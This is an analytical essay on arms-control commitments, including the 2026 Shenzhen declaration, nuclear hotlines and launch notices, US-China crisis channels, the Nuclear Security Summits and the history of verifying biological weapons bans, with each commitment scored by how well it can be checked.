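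On January 3, 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." This statement scores a 0. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned that any country interfering would face consequences it had never experienced in its history, and three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert.

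Trump, Xi and Putin promised less at Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The first three points of their four-point declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth repeats the Geneva sentence and adds that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This is only a political commitment. The presidents did not settle when the talks would happen, what format they would take, or how senior the officials would be, and they promised no limit on any weapon.

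Their officials have since described the plan in different ways. Foreign Minister Wang Yi of China said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level, The Korea Times reported. On November 20, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the summit a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks between either two or three countries, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). On November 25, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov was slightly more positive. He said the three foreign ministries would continue work on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026). The declaration therefore scores 0 so far, and a single meeting of officials would raise its score to 1.

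China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi left that condition out of the remarks he released before the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission is encouraging, but the condition may still stand in private. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

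### Is the sentence worth repeating?

The Congressional Research Service (2021) noted that some experts expected leaders to help efforts against proliferation by reaffirming that nuclear war cannot be won, because this would make nuclear weapons look less valuable to other governments. The UN secretary-general also welcomed the 2021 declaration, especially its statement that nuclear war cannot be won, according to the UN's *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

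The war in Ukraine offers some further evidence that leaders' declarations help. Putin has not used a nuclear weapon there, and governments pressing him not to could cite the declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Biden and Xi restated it in Bali in November 2022, according to the White House, and opposed nuclear threats in Ukraine. Two days later the leaders' declaration of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, called such threats inadmissible. It is hard to say how much these statements mattered, because Washington was also privately warning Moscow of severe consequences and the military gains from a nuclear strike were doubtful.

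Critics point out that the declaration repeats old language and promises less than before. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (*Newsweek*, 2026), Croucher mocked the Shenzhen text for recycling a 1985 vow while naming none of the wars under way. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the text useful but far from sufficient, noting that the 2022 version had at least included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The promised dialogue is not very new either, because the three countries have had a formal forum on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010. Kimball says that forum has produced no tangible results on arms control. Only six months before the Shenzhen text, Xi and Putin jointly condemned Washington's "irresponsible" nuclear policy and its planned Golden Dome missile shield, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's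 irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

Putin endorsed the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 2021 and 2022, then made nuclear threats. Strictly speaking, he did not break it. A leader can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten one to frighten other countries out of helping his enemy. The threat is frightening because everyone agrees with the statement. The statement does not forbid threats or the first use of a weapon, or require any government to change how it keeps its forces. This seems a bigger weakness than Putin's bad faith, since an honest signatory could behave exactly as he did.

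The declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has mattered most when the leaders who made it also gave their officials work to do. Reagan and Gorbachev did this in 1985, and Biden and Putin's 2021 statement led to at least three meetings. When the leaders of five nuclear powers repeated the declaration in 2022, they gave their officials no new work.

### Lines and notices between Washington and Moscow

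The practical instruments have a longer record of use.

| Instrument | What it provides | The leaders' part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Written messages between the two leaders | Approved it, without a summit | 1 |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | A promise to consult urgently if nuclear war threatens | Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in Washington | 0 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Offices that exchange notices day and night | Reagan and Gorbachev ordered the first study in 1985 | 1 |
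| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile launches | Their foreign ministers signed it at the Moscow summit | 2 |
| Joint early-warning center, 2000 | American and Russian officers sharing launch data in one room | Clinton and Putin signed it in Moscow | 0 |

The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. Diplomats signed the agreement in Geneva the next June, and the line opened on August 30, 1963. The designers chose text rather than a red telephone because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or say something rash, and a written message gives advisers time to read it. Teleprinters at the Pentagon and in Moscow exchanged messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through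 Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the other. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature. Satellite links and fax machines came later.

The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War of June 1967. Premier Alexei Kosygin sent a message on the morning Israel attacked Egypt, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers sent planes toward it. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were going to help the ship. Without that message, the Soviet vessels shadowing the fleet might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

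This is probably the clearest case of a hotline clearing up a specific misunderstanding before it could do harm. But two days later Kosygin used the line to warn that the Soviet Union would act, with military force if necessary, unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria within hours. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and he moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day, after Israel had taken the Golan Heights, so the hotline was only partly responsible.

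The June 1973 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to start urgent consultations whenever a risk of nuclear conflict appeared. That October, as the Soviet Union's ally Egypt was losing another war to Israel, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that Soviet forces might step in alone if the United States would not join them in enforcing a ceasefire. Nixon's advisers met that night and put American forces around the world on higher alert before replying. Brezhnev's message arrived through his ambassador, and neither government treated the agreement as a procedure to follow. This is not surprising, because the agreement had created no office and named nobody to call.

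The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoided that mistake. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea, and American and Soviet officials worked out a design less than two years after the Geneva summit. One center is in the State Department and the other in the Russian defense ministry. Duty officers staff both centers around the clock and send notices in fixed formats, which leave little to misread. The centers were never meant for crisis talks between leaders. They carried the data for the INF Treaty, START I and New START, including more than 25,000 notices under New START by early 2023. Each center scores only a 1 as a channel, though the treaties it served scored higher.

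Under the 1988 agreement, each country must also use the centers to announce the date, launch area and impact area of any land- or submarine-based long-range missile it is about to fire. A government cannot easily cheat, because the other side's satellites would detect the heat of an unannounced launch. The satellites provide outside evidence of changed conduct, so the launch notices score a 2.

These notices have outlasted nearly every other arrangement. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, his government said it would keep sending them. On November 21, 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with dummy warheads. It gave the United States about 30 minutes' warning through the centers, although the agreement probably did not cover a missile of that range. Russia did not want American officers to mistake a conventional strike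 for a nuclear one. The arrangement seems to survive because a government that wants to be understood will send a warning even during a war.

Declarations and hotlines do little about false alarms. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was an error. In both cases people resolved the alarm within minutes by judgment or by checking other sensors. They did not have time to wait for the other government to translate a message and reply.

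### The early-warning center that nobody built

In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that looked like an American submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. The rocket was for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew.

Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Moscow in September 1998 to share missile warning data. Both governments worried that the date change at the end of 1999 might cause computer errors, so as a trial, Russian officers spent several weeks beside Americans at an air base in Colorado, watching for false alarms. The trial went smoothly. On June 4, 2000, Clinton and Putin signed an agreement in Moscow to open a permanent center there the next year, but it never opened. American and Russian officers would have worked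 there side by side, each with launch data from their own country's satellites and radars, so that they could ask each other about anything odd.

The immediate obstacle was that the two governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax American equipment for the shared warning center, or on who would pay if someone working on it caused an accident. But they had found ways around the same disputes over American help in dismantling Soviet weapons. The better explanation is that neither government wanted the center enough. Russia's warning satellites were failing, and its officers had reason not to reveal the gaps. The Bush administration left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and had other priorities. Skeptics also doubted that officers in a crisis would trust a screen whose contents the other country had selected. The center would have been most useful in quiet times, though, for alarms like the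 one in 1995.

Putin suggested reviving the project in 2007, and Obama and Medvedev promised to do so in 2009. Presidents had endorsed it repeatedly over eleven years, so it plainly had leaders' approval, yet it still scores a 0. No military command needed the center for its daily work, so nobody inside either government had a reason to fight over the tax clause.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

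China and the United States set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defense ministries in 2008. The lines have often failed when Americans most wanted them. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American diplomats and officers telephoned for hours before anyone with authority would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that such calls had rung for hours in empty rooms.

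In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence reports suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming. Li took another call from Milley in January 2021.

In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China canceled talks between American and Chinese regional commanders, yearly talks on defense policy and meetings on safety at sea. The defense telephone link stayed open in principle. But when an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart that day and the Chinese ministry refused. It later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

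Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and the two countries' top officers spoke by video the next month. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade, and American commanders reported far fewer after the summit. One could give this a 2, though Chinese ships and aircraft kept harassing those of American allies, and the evidence of fewer intercepts comes only from the US military. American and Chinese officials also met on arms control that November, but China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. According to the Arms Control Association, this year's quiet talks on whether China has resumed nuclear testing took place on the sidelines of other meetings.

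The latest promise came during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when the Chinese and US militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that officials had been discussing better channels before the visit, so the presidents were pushing existing work forward. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an attempt to make stability more durable than the two leaders' friendship (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

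A U.S.-China working group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3. A Pentagon office director led the American side and a senior colonel led the Chinese side, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They agreed that practical measures were important and discussed additional channels. This was the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The group meets every year, so the talks might well have happened without the summit.

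The memorandum may be held up in Washington. In the Russian magazine *Profile*, Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were delaying it. Negotiators had hoped to finish it before the Shenzhen summit. On the day of the summit, US and Chinese officers were in Shanghai for the yearly talks on safety at sea, where they reviewed how both sides had followed existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). That account does not mention a signed memorandum. The contacts score 1, and the September promise to improve them still scores 0.

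### What makes a line get answered

The hotline between Moscow and Washington carries written messages, which duty officers receive without committing their governments to anything. A minister, by contrast, can refuse a phone call as a protest. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia in protest in 2022, but it kept the hotline and launch notices running because both governments treat them as equipment rather than as a favor to the other side.

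Beijing has tended not to make that distinction. Chinese officers usually cannot speak for their government in a crisis until the party leadership has decided what happened and what to say, which would explain some of the silence in 2001. Chinese officials also argue that American patrols near their coast cause the danger, and that a reliable crisis line would mainly make it safer for the Americans to keep flying them. By that reasoning, refusing a call keeps the risk visible. Americans reply that a collision would also endanger Chinese crews, as it did in 2001, when a Chinese pilot died.

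China warns other countries of missile launches when it has its own reasons to. Before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, its first such test there in more than 40 years, it notified the United States, although no agreement between them required it. It has also had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009. A similar agreement with Washington would probably be easier to keep than a promise to answer hotline calls, because the sender chooses when to give notice and loses nothing if the other side understands what it is doing.

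The memorandum under negotiation and the planned AI incident channel would both be more useful if they provided for written messages, duty officers at both ends and a daily test. An official would then have to give a deliberate order to silence either line, and the other government would notice within a day. These provisions would not oblige anyone in Beijing to reply, but an American warning would at least arrive.

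## Did the Nuclear Security Summits secure nuclear material?

Hotlines and launch notices help governments that already have nuclear weapons avoid mistakes, but they don't protect against a terrorist group that gets the material for a bomb. That material could be highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, or plutonium that a reprocessing plant has separated from spent reactor fuel. No terrorist group has the industry needed to make either, so a group would have to steal or buy the material. Building and delivering a bomb would be easier than making the material. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, describes a crude device that a truck or small boat could carry into a city.

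Much of this material had nothing to do with weapons programs. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied universities and laboratories in friendly countries with research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU). *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty* (Bunn, Roth and Tobey, 2019) reports that authorities have repeatedly seized stolen HEU or plutonium, but made no such seizures between 2011 and the report's publication.

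In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called on governments to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years, according to the White House's *Advancing Global Nuclear Security* (2014). Leaders then met at Nuclear Security Summits in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

### How the organizers got promises

According to Holgate, experts already knew how to protect nuclear material, but governments were unwilling to pay for it or to close facilities that their scientists liked, and only leaders could overrule those objections. The organizers invited about 50 countries, which held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, and met outside the United Nations to avoid its slow negotiating procedures. They did not invite Iran or North Korea.

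Every participant had to accept each summit's communiqué, so it contained little that any of them disliked. The organizers therefore also expected each leader to bring a "house gift", a promise about what that leader's own country would do. American embassies spent months before each summit suggesting gifts and offering technical help.

From 2012, groups of willing countries also made joint promises, which the organizers called "gift baskets". A basket on guarding against insider threats, for example, needed agreement only from the countries that signed it. According to *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026), governments later turned several baskets into circulars of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which any member state can join.

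### How much material the summits removed

The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from probably a little above 32 in April 2010, when the first summit met, to 22 in 2018. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) says the number was "down from more than 50". This common comparison is misleading because the higher figure is a peak from long before the summits. NTI has published its own count only since January 2012, when its first Nuclear Security Index ranked 32 countries that had such material, as Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012) reported. The count was 25 in the 2014 edition, 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018.

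Estimates of how many countries gave up all their material also differ. Neakrase says 15, Obama said more than a dozen, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues say at least eight of the summit participants. These figures may be compatible, because some of the countries never attended a summit and the counts probably start from different dates.

The removals were small by weight. The Obama administration (2016) put them at several tons, out of a world stock of well over a thousand. The Obama White House fact sheet *Highly Enriched Uranium Minimization Activities Since March 2014* lists about 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States removed from ten countries, or confirmed that they had disposed of, in the two years it covers. That is enough for at most 18 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. But a thief needs only one poorly guarded building,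 so emptying a building matters more than its share of the world's stock suggests. The Nuclear Security Summit website lists 24 research reactors and isotope plants in 15 countries that had shut down or switched to low-enriched fuel, which is useless for a bomb.

### What was already under way

The United States was collecting nuclear material for years before the first summit in 2010. After the Soviet collapse, American programs helped to remove or lock up material in the former Soviet republics, and they expanded worldwide after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Germany had been returning highly enriched uranium (HEU) to the United States since 1996, more than 135 kilograms in all, according to the White House's *Removal of HEU and plutonium from Germany*. The two governments did announce another shipment at the 2016 summit. A diplomat at the U.S. Mission to the United Nations said in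 2011 that crediting the summit with everything done since 2010 would be an overstatement, but that some of it would almost certainly not have happened without the summit's "forcing effect".

Argentina is a typical case of a summit deadline prompting a country to finish work already under way. Over many years, Argentina and the United States had removed more than 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the country. About four kilograms remained in a form that the United States could not take back, according to the White House's *Downblending in Argentina*, and Argentina disposed of it in time for the 2016 summit.

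Ukraine is the strongest case for the summits. American officials had tried for years to persuade Kyiv to give up its HEU. At the 2010 summit President Viktor Yanukovych agreed to do so before the next one, and he received a meeting with Obama and a promise of a new research facility in Kharkiv. Ukraine shipped the last of its more than 200 kilograms to Russia in March 2012, days before the next summit, in Seoul. The material had been stored at three sites. Russia seized one when it took Crimea in 2014, and its forces shelled another, an institute in Kharkiv, in 2022.

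Japan shows both the strength and the weakness of letting countries choose their own commitments. In 2014 it promised to send the United States hundreds of kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from a research laboratory, and ships carrying the material left days before the 2016 summit. But Japan kept more than 40 tons of separated plutonium from its civilian power program, most of it stored in Britain and France, because the stock was part of its energy policy.

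The deadline probably also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered material in transit between countries. Governments agreed in 2005 to extend it to material and facilities within countries, but two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the amendment. The number of ratifications grew four- or fivefold after 2009. The United States ratified only in 2015, five years after hosting the first summit. The last ratification needed came a week after the final summit, and the amendment took effect in May 2016.

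### What the pledges left out

Nobody had the right to inspect whether a country had kept its promises. Holgate notes, in the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, that there are still no binding international rules or inspections to verify nuclear security, because governments treat it as a purely national matter. The summits relied on countries to report their own progress, and the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016) based its list of achievements on those reports. Outsiders did some checking, as when *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann, 2012) used open sources to track the first round of pledges before the Seoul summit.

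Even the number of commitments is uncertain. Obama told the 2016 summit, the last of the four, that countries had made about 260 commitments and carried out three-quarters of them. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 over all four summits. The 2016 summit can hardly have added the other 675, so the two counts must have used different definitions, and the three-quarters figure depends on which commitments are included.

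The largest gap in the summits' work was military material. About 83 percent of weapons-usable material belonged to military programs and lay outside any international arrangement, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*. The communiqués restated governments' responsibility to guard it. The United States and Britain also described some of their own precautions, which gave outsiders some information about their policies but no way to check them.

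Russia, which had the largest stock of highly enriched uranium, did not attend the 2016 summit. Relations had collapsed after Russia seized Crimea, and it complained that a small group of countries was trying to dictate to international organizations. It also cut back its joint security work with the United States.

The summits never met Obama's original goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and probably could not have, since nobody had defined "vulnerable". In *Nuclear Security* (2019), Christopher Ford, a State Department official in the first Trump administration, called some of the aims "more ambitious than the facts would justify", though he thought the summits had drawn useful attention to the problem. In August 2014, five months after the summit in The Hague, an insider sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium, a country that had taken part in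 every summit. The sabotage caused about €30 million in damage, and a seven-year investigation ended without charges.

The promises deserve different scores, depending on who could check them:

| Promise | Who could check it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear all weapons-usable material out of a country without nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors, who already audited the material, and the crews who took it away | 3 |
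| Ratify the amended convention and pass laws to match | Anyone can read the laws, but not see how guards apply them | 2 |
| Guard civilian sites better | The owner, and IAEA reviewers if the government invites them | 1 |
| Protect military stocks | Nobody outside the country | 0 |

A score of 2 seems fair for the series as a whole. The clearances earn a 3, partly through luck, because the IAEA already inspected civilian material in these countries to make sure that their governments were not building bombs. The summits therefore did not have to invent a way of checking.

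### After the leaders stopped meeting

At the last summit the participants adopted action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two coalitions, and set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials to continue the work. William Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, expected the voluntary pledges, progress reports and contact group to last. By 2019 Tobey, Bunn and Roth had found that the action plans led to little action and that no existing forum had replaced the summits. The contact group went dormant during the pandemic. In 2024 ministers at the IAEA's nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration, though more than 70 countries supported a statement by its co-presidents.

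Some of the work has continued without leaders' summits. Belgium and the United States lead work under the IAEA circular on insider threats, and their 2024 symposium drew participants from more than 50 countries. In 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the parties to the amended convention still agreed on a detailed outcome document.

In the 2023 edition of NTI's nuclear security index, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. The newest edition, which NTI (2026) published in September, reports steep declines in Russia and the United States, which together have 79 percent of all weapons-usable material. The American drop is the largest NTI has recorded for any country, mainly because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost much of its independence. The index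 uses public information, so it measures laws and institutions better than physical security, and a lower American score does not mean that material there has become easier to steal this year.

The same caution applies to the good scores, but some of the gaps are basic. NTI (2026) found that of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require staff to report suspicious behavior by colleagues, and only 12 require yearly cybersecurity checks. A US-Russian initiative against nuclear terrorism, begun in 2006, had grown to 89 members before it paused over the war in Ukraine. Its American-led successor has 63 members, and Russia, China and India are not among them.

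The sites have also become more dangerous. Russian troops have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since 2022. Before the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, Iran reportedly moved about 400 kilograms of HEU. That is nearly as much as the United States reported for ten countries in the last two years of the summits.

### Did it help to meet four times?

The argument for repeating a summit is that leaders who make a public promise know they will soon face the same people again. The Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security* credits the Nuclear Security Summits with letting leaders hold one another accountable in this way. Whether this is true also matters for other recurring summits, including the AI summits that began in 2023.

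The slowdown after the summits ended in 2016 is only weak evidence that they had been working. Only two countries have cleared out their nuclear material since then, according to Neakrase, but progress had already slowed while the leaders were still meeting. NTI's count of countries with such material fell by seven between its first two editions and by only one between the second and third. The easy cases went first, and nine of the 22 countries left in 2018 had nuclear weapons and were not going to give up their material for any summit. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, attributes part of the later regression to the earlier success.

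The amended convention offers a better test, because many countries could still have joined. About 20 to 25 had ratified it by 2009, or five or six a year since 2005. Between 2009 and 2016, about eleven ratified each year. NTI says 47 countries have yet to ratify, so no more than about 45 can have done so in the ten years since 2016, or fewer than five a year. The pace of ratification therefore roughly doubled during the summits and then fell back. Some slowdown was likely anyway, since the most eager governments had already joined and the amendment no longer needed more ratifications to take effect.

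Ukraine and Japan both finished their clearances days before the summit that followed their promise, which also suggests that the next meeting mattered. Governments sometimes save finished work to announce at a summit, which makes the deadline look more effective than it was. That can't explain Ukraine's timing, because the work there began only after the first summit. A single summit would probably have obtained Yanukovych's promise, but it would have given him no deadline for keeping it.

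Holding repeated summits probably helped, mostly with tasks that a government could finish in two years and that its own leader could order. It did much less to improve the guarding of military stocks, a task with no clear end point, and it could not keep Russia attending.

Governments can next report on their progress at the 2027 review conference of the amended convention. Neakrase wants each conference to set the date of the next, because one now takes place only if a majority of the parties ask for it. That would restore the regular deadline, though for officials and ministers rather than presidents.

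## What have leaders achieved against biological weapons?

Leaders have renounced biological weapons, admitted to making them and paid to clean up after them, but no international body has ever had a standing right to inspect every country for them. The Nuclear Security Summits had an easier task because enriched uranium is hard to make and inspectors can weigh it. A biological weapon is a living germ or a toxin (a poison that a living thing makes), and a laboratory can grow a large stock of germs from one vial within weeks.

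### Nixon's decision and a treaty without inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defenses such as vaccines. He did this without a summit and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. His reasons were mostly practical. Biological weapons act slowly and can drift back onto the army that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They are also cheap, so American research risked showing poorer countries an easy way to threaten American cities.

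Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the program's main laboratory, became a cancer research center. The one known lapse came to light in 1975, when Senate investigators revealed that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

Moscow may not have believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its biological weapons program. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI added to Soviet doubts by using double agents to tell Soviet intelligence that the program was continuing in secret. Nobody knows how much this influenced Soviet decisions, but the announcement gave Soviet officials no way to verify that the program had ended.

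Nixon's decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which Britain had proposed and which opened for signature in April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and each had nine months to destroy any it held. The convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

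The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union had always resisted them and partly because Western governments thought the weapons had too little military value for cheating to matter much. They also doubted that inspections could work. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible from space, but a steel tank in an ordinary building can grow anthrax bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb.

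Because of this problem, the ban covers any germ or toxin, in any quantity, that a country cannot justify for a peaceful purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiating room, explains that this wording keeps the ban relevant whatever scientists discover. It also means that an inspector has to judge both what a laboratory is doing and why. The problem has grown since 1972. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) observes that a modern weapon may consist of data, design tools and DNA synthesis spread over several places, with no single object to ban.

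The convention scores a 1. Its members hold regular conferences, and since the late 1980s they have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, though only about half take part. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), CBW Events gives the convention a major share of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. This is plausible, because the ban makes the weapons shameful to own. But most governments had little use for them anyway, so it is hard to say how many the treaty stopped.

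### The program behind the Soviet signature

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons program. Around 1973 its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax within a year of receiving the order.

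In April 1979 at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this believable. The US government said in 1980 that it suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but it could not prove this. Satellite photographs of the buildings did not show what was inside.

The proof came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Gorbachev in 1990 but did not go public, probably because they were also negotiating with him over German unification and nuclear cuts.

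In January 1991 Soviet officials let an American and British team visit four sites. They kept the visitors out of some rooms, but the team still saw far more capacity than vaccine research seemed to require. A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. One member, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, later defected to the United States. He wrote that he saw no weapons program at the American sites, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report claiming there was one.

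### Yeltsin's admissions and the trilateral visits

Boris Yeltsin made admissions that Gorbachev had avoided. In late January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, he said publicly that his country had lagged in carrying out the convention, and he soon told Bush in person that the weapons program had existed. In April he banned the work by decree. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the Communist Party chief at the time. He could blame a government that no longer existed. He also needed Western aid, and American law tied some of it to Russia's compliance with arms control agreements.

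Scientists who examined the outbreak from 1992 onward confirmed his account. They found that on one day in early April, nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

Russia's official declaration to the United Nations that summer disclosed much less than Yeltsin's remarks had, and it denied that the country had ever stockpiled the weapons. American and British officials pressed for more. In September 1992 senior diplomats from the three countries met in Moscow and issued a joint statement. Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programs and dissolved the responsible department in the defense ministry. It also agreed to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site at any time. The visitors could go wherever they liked, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Russian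 teams would then make similar visits to the United States and Britain. The three governments postponed visits to military sites until they had negotiated rules for them.

The first visits took place in October 1993, more than a year after the statement, and others followed in early 1994. Visitors found idle production lines and shrinking staffs. They also found reinforced buildings and large incubators that were hard to explain as part of a civilian vaccine business, though owning them broke no rule. Russian teams visited Western sites, including an Indiana plant that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax and that the drug company Pfizer later bought.

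The process broke down over military sites, most importantly the laboratories at Sverdlovsk (by then Yekaterinburg), Kirov and Sergiyev Posad. Russian negotiators demanded equal access to American and British military laboratories. This was fair in principle, and both Western governments had accepted reciprocal visits. But they regarded Russia as the only one of the three with a recent program to account for, while the Russian military wanted all three countries treated as equal suspects. American companies and the Pentagon also disliked admitting inspectors to their own sites. President Clinton raised the subject with Yeltsin but never made other cooperation depend on it, and by 1996 the talks had petered out.

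Yeltsin's order was clear, so the failure had more to do with the people responsible for carrying it out. He put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the Soviet chemical weapons program, in charge of disarmament, then dismissed him in 1994. The officers who would have had to open the military laboratories had spent their careers hiding them, and Yeltsin needed the army's support.

The civilian part of the process scores a 2, because visitors saw that much of the network had stopped working. The military part scores a 0. The State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive program, which Russia denies. Satellite images show large new buildings at Sergiyev Posad but not what they are for.

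Kazakhstan inherited the Stepnogorsk plant from the same Soviet network but handled it very differently. Its government did not want the weapons, let Americans into the plant in 1995 and accepted American money to dismantle it. This outcome scores a 3.

### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

While the trilateral visits were failing, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections for everyone. Scientists had discussed such schemes for years, including at the unofficial Pugwash conferences. In his 1998 State of the Union address, Clinton called for an international inspection system. By 2001 the negotiators had a draft of about 200 pages with three main provisions:

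- **Declarations.** Each government would list the laboratories and factories that mattered most, such as those working on defenses against biological weapons.
- **Visits.** Small teams would visit some of the listed sites, chosen at random.
- **Investigations.** A country could ask for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak, and a council of member states would vote on the request.

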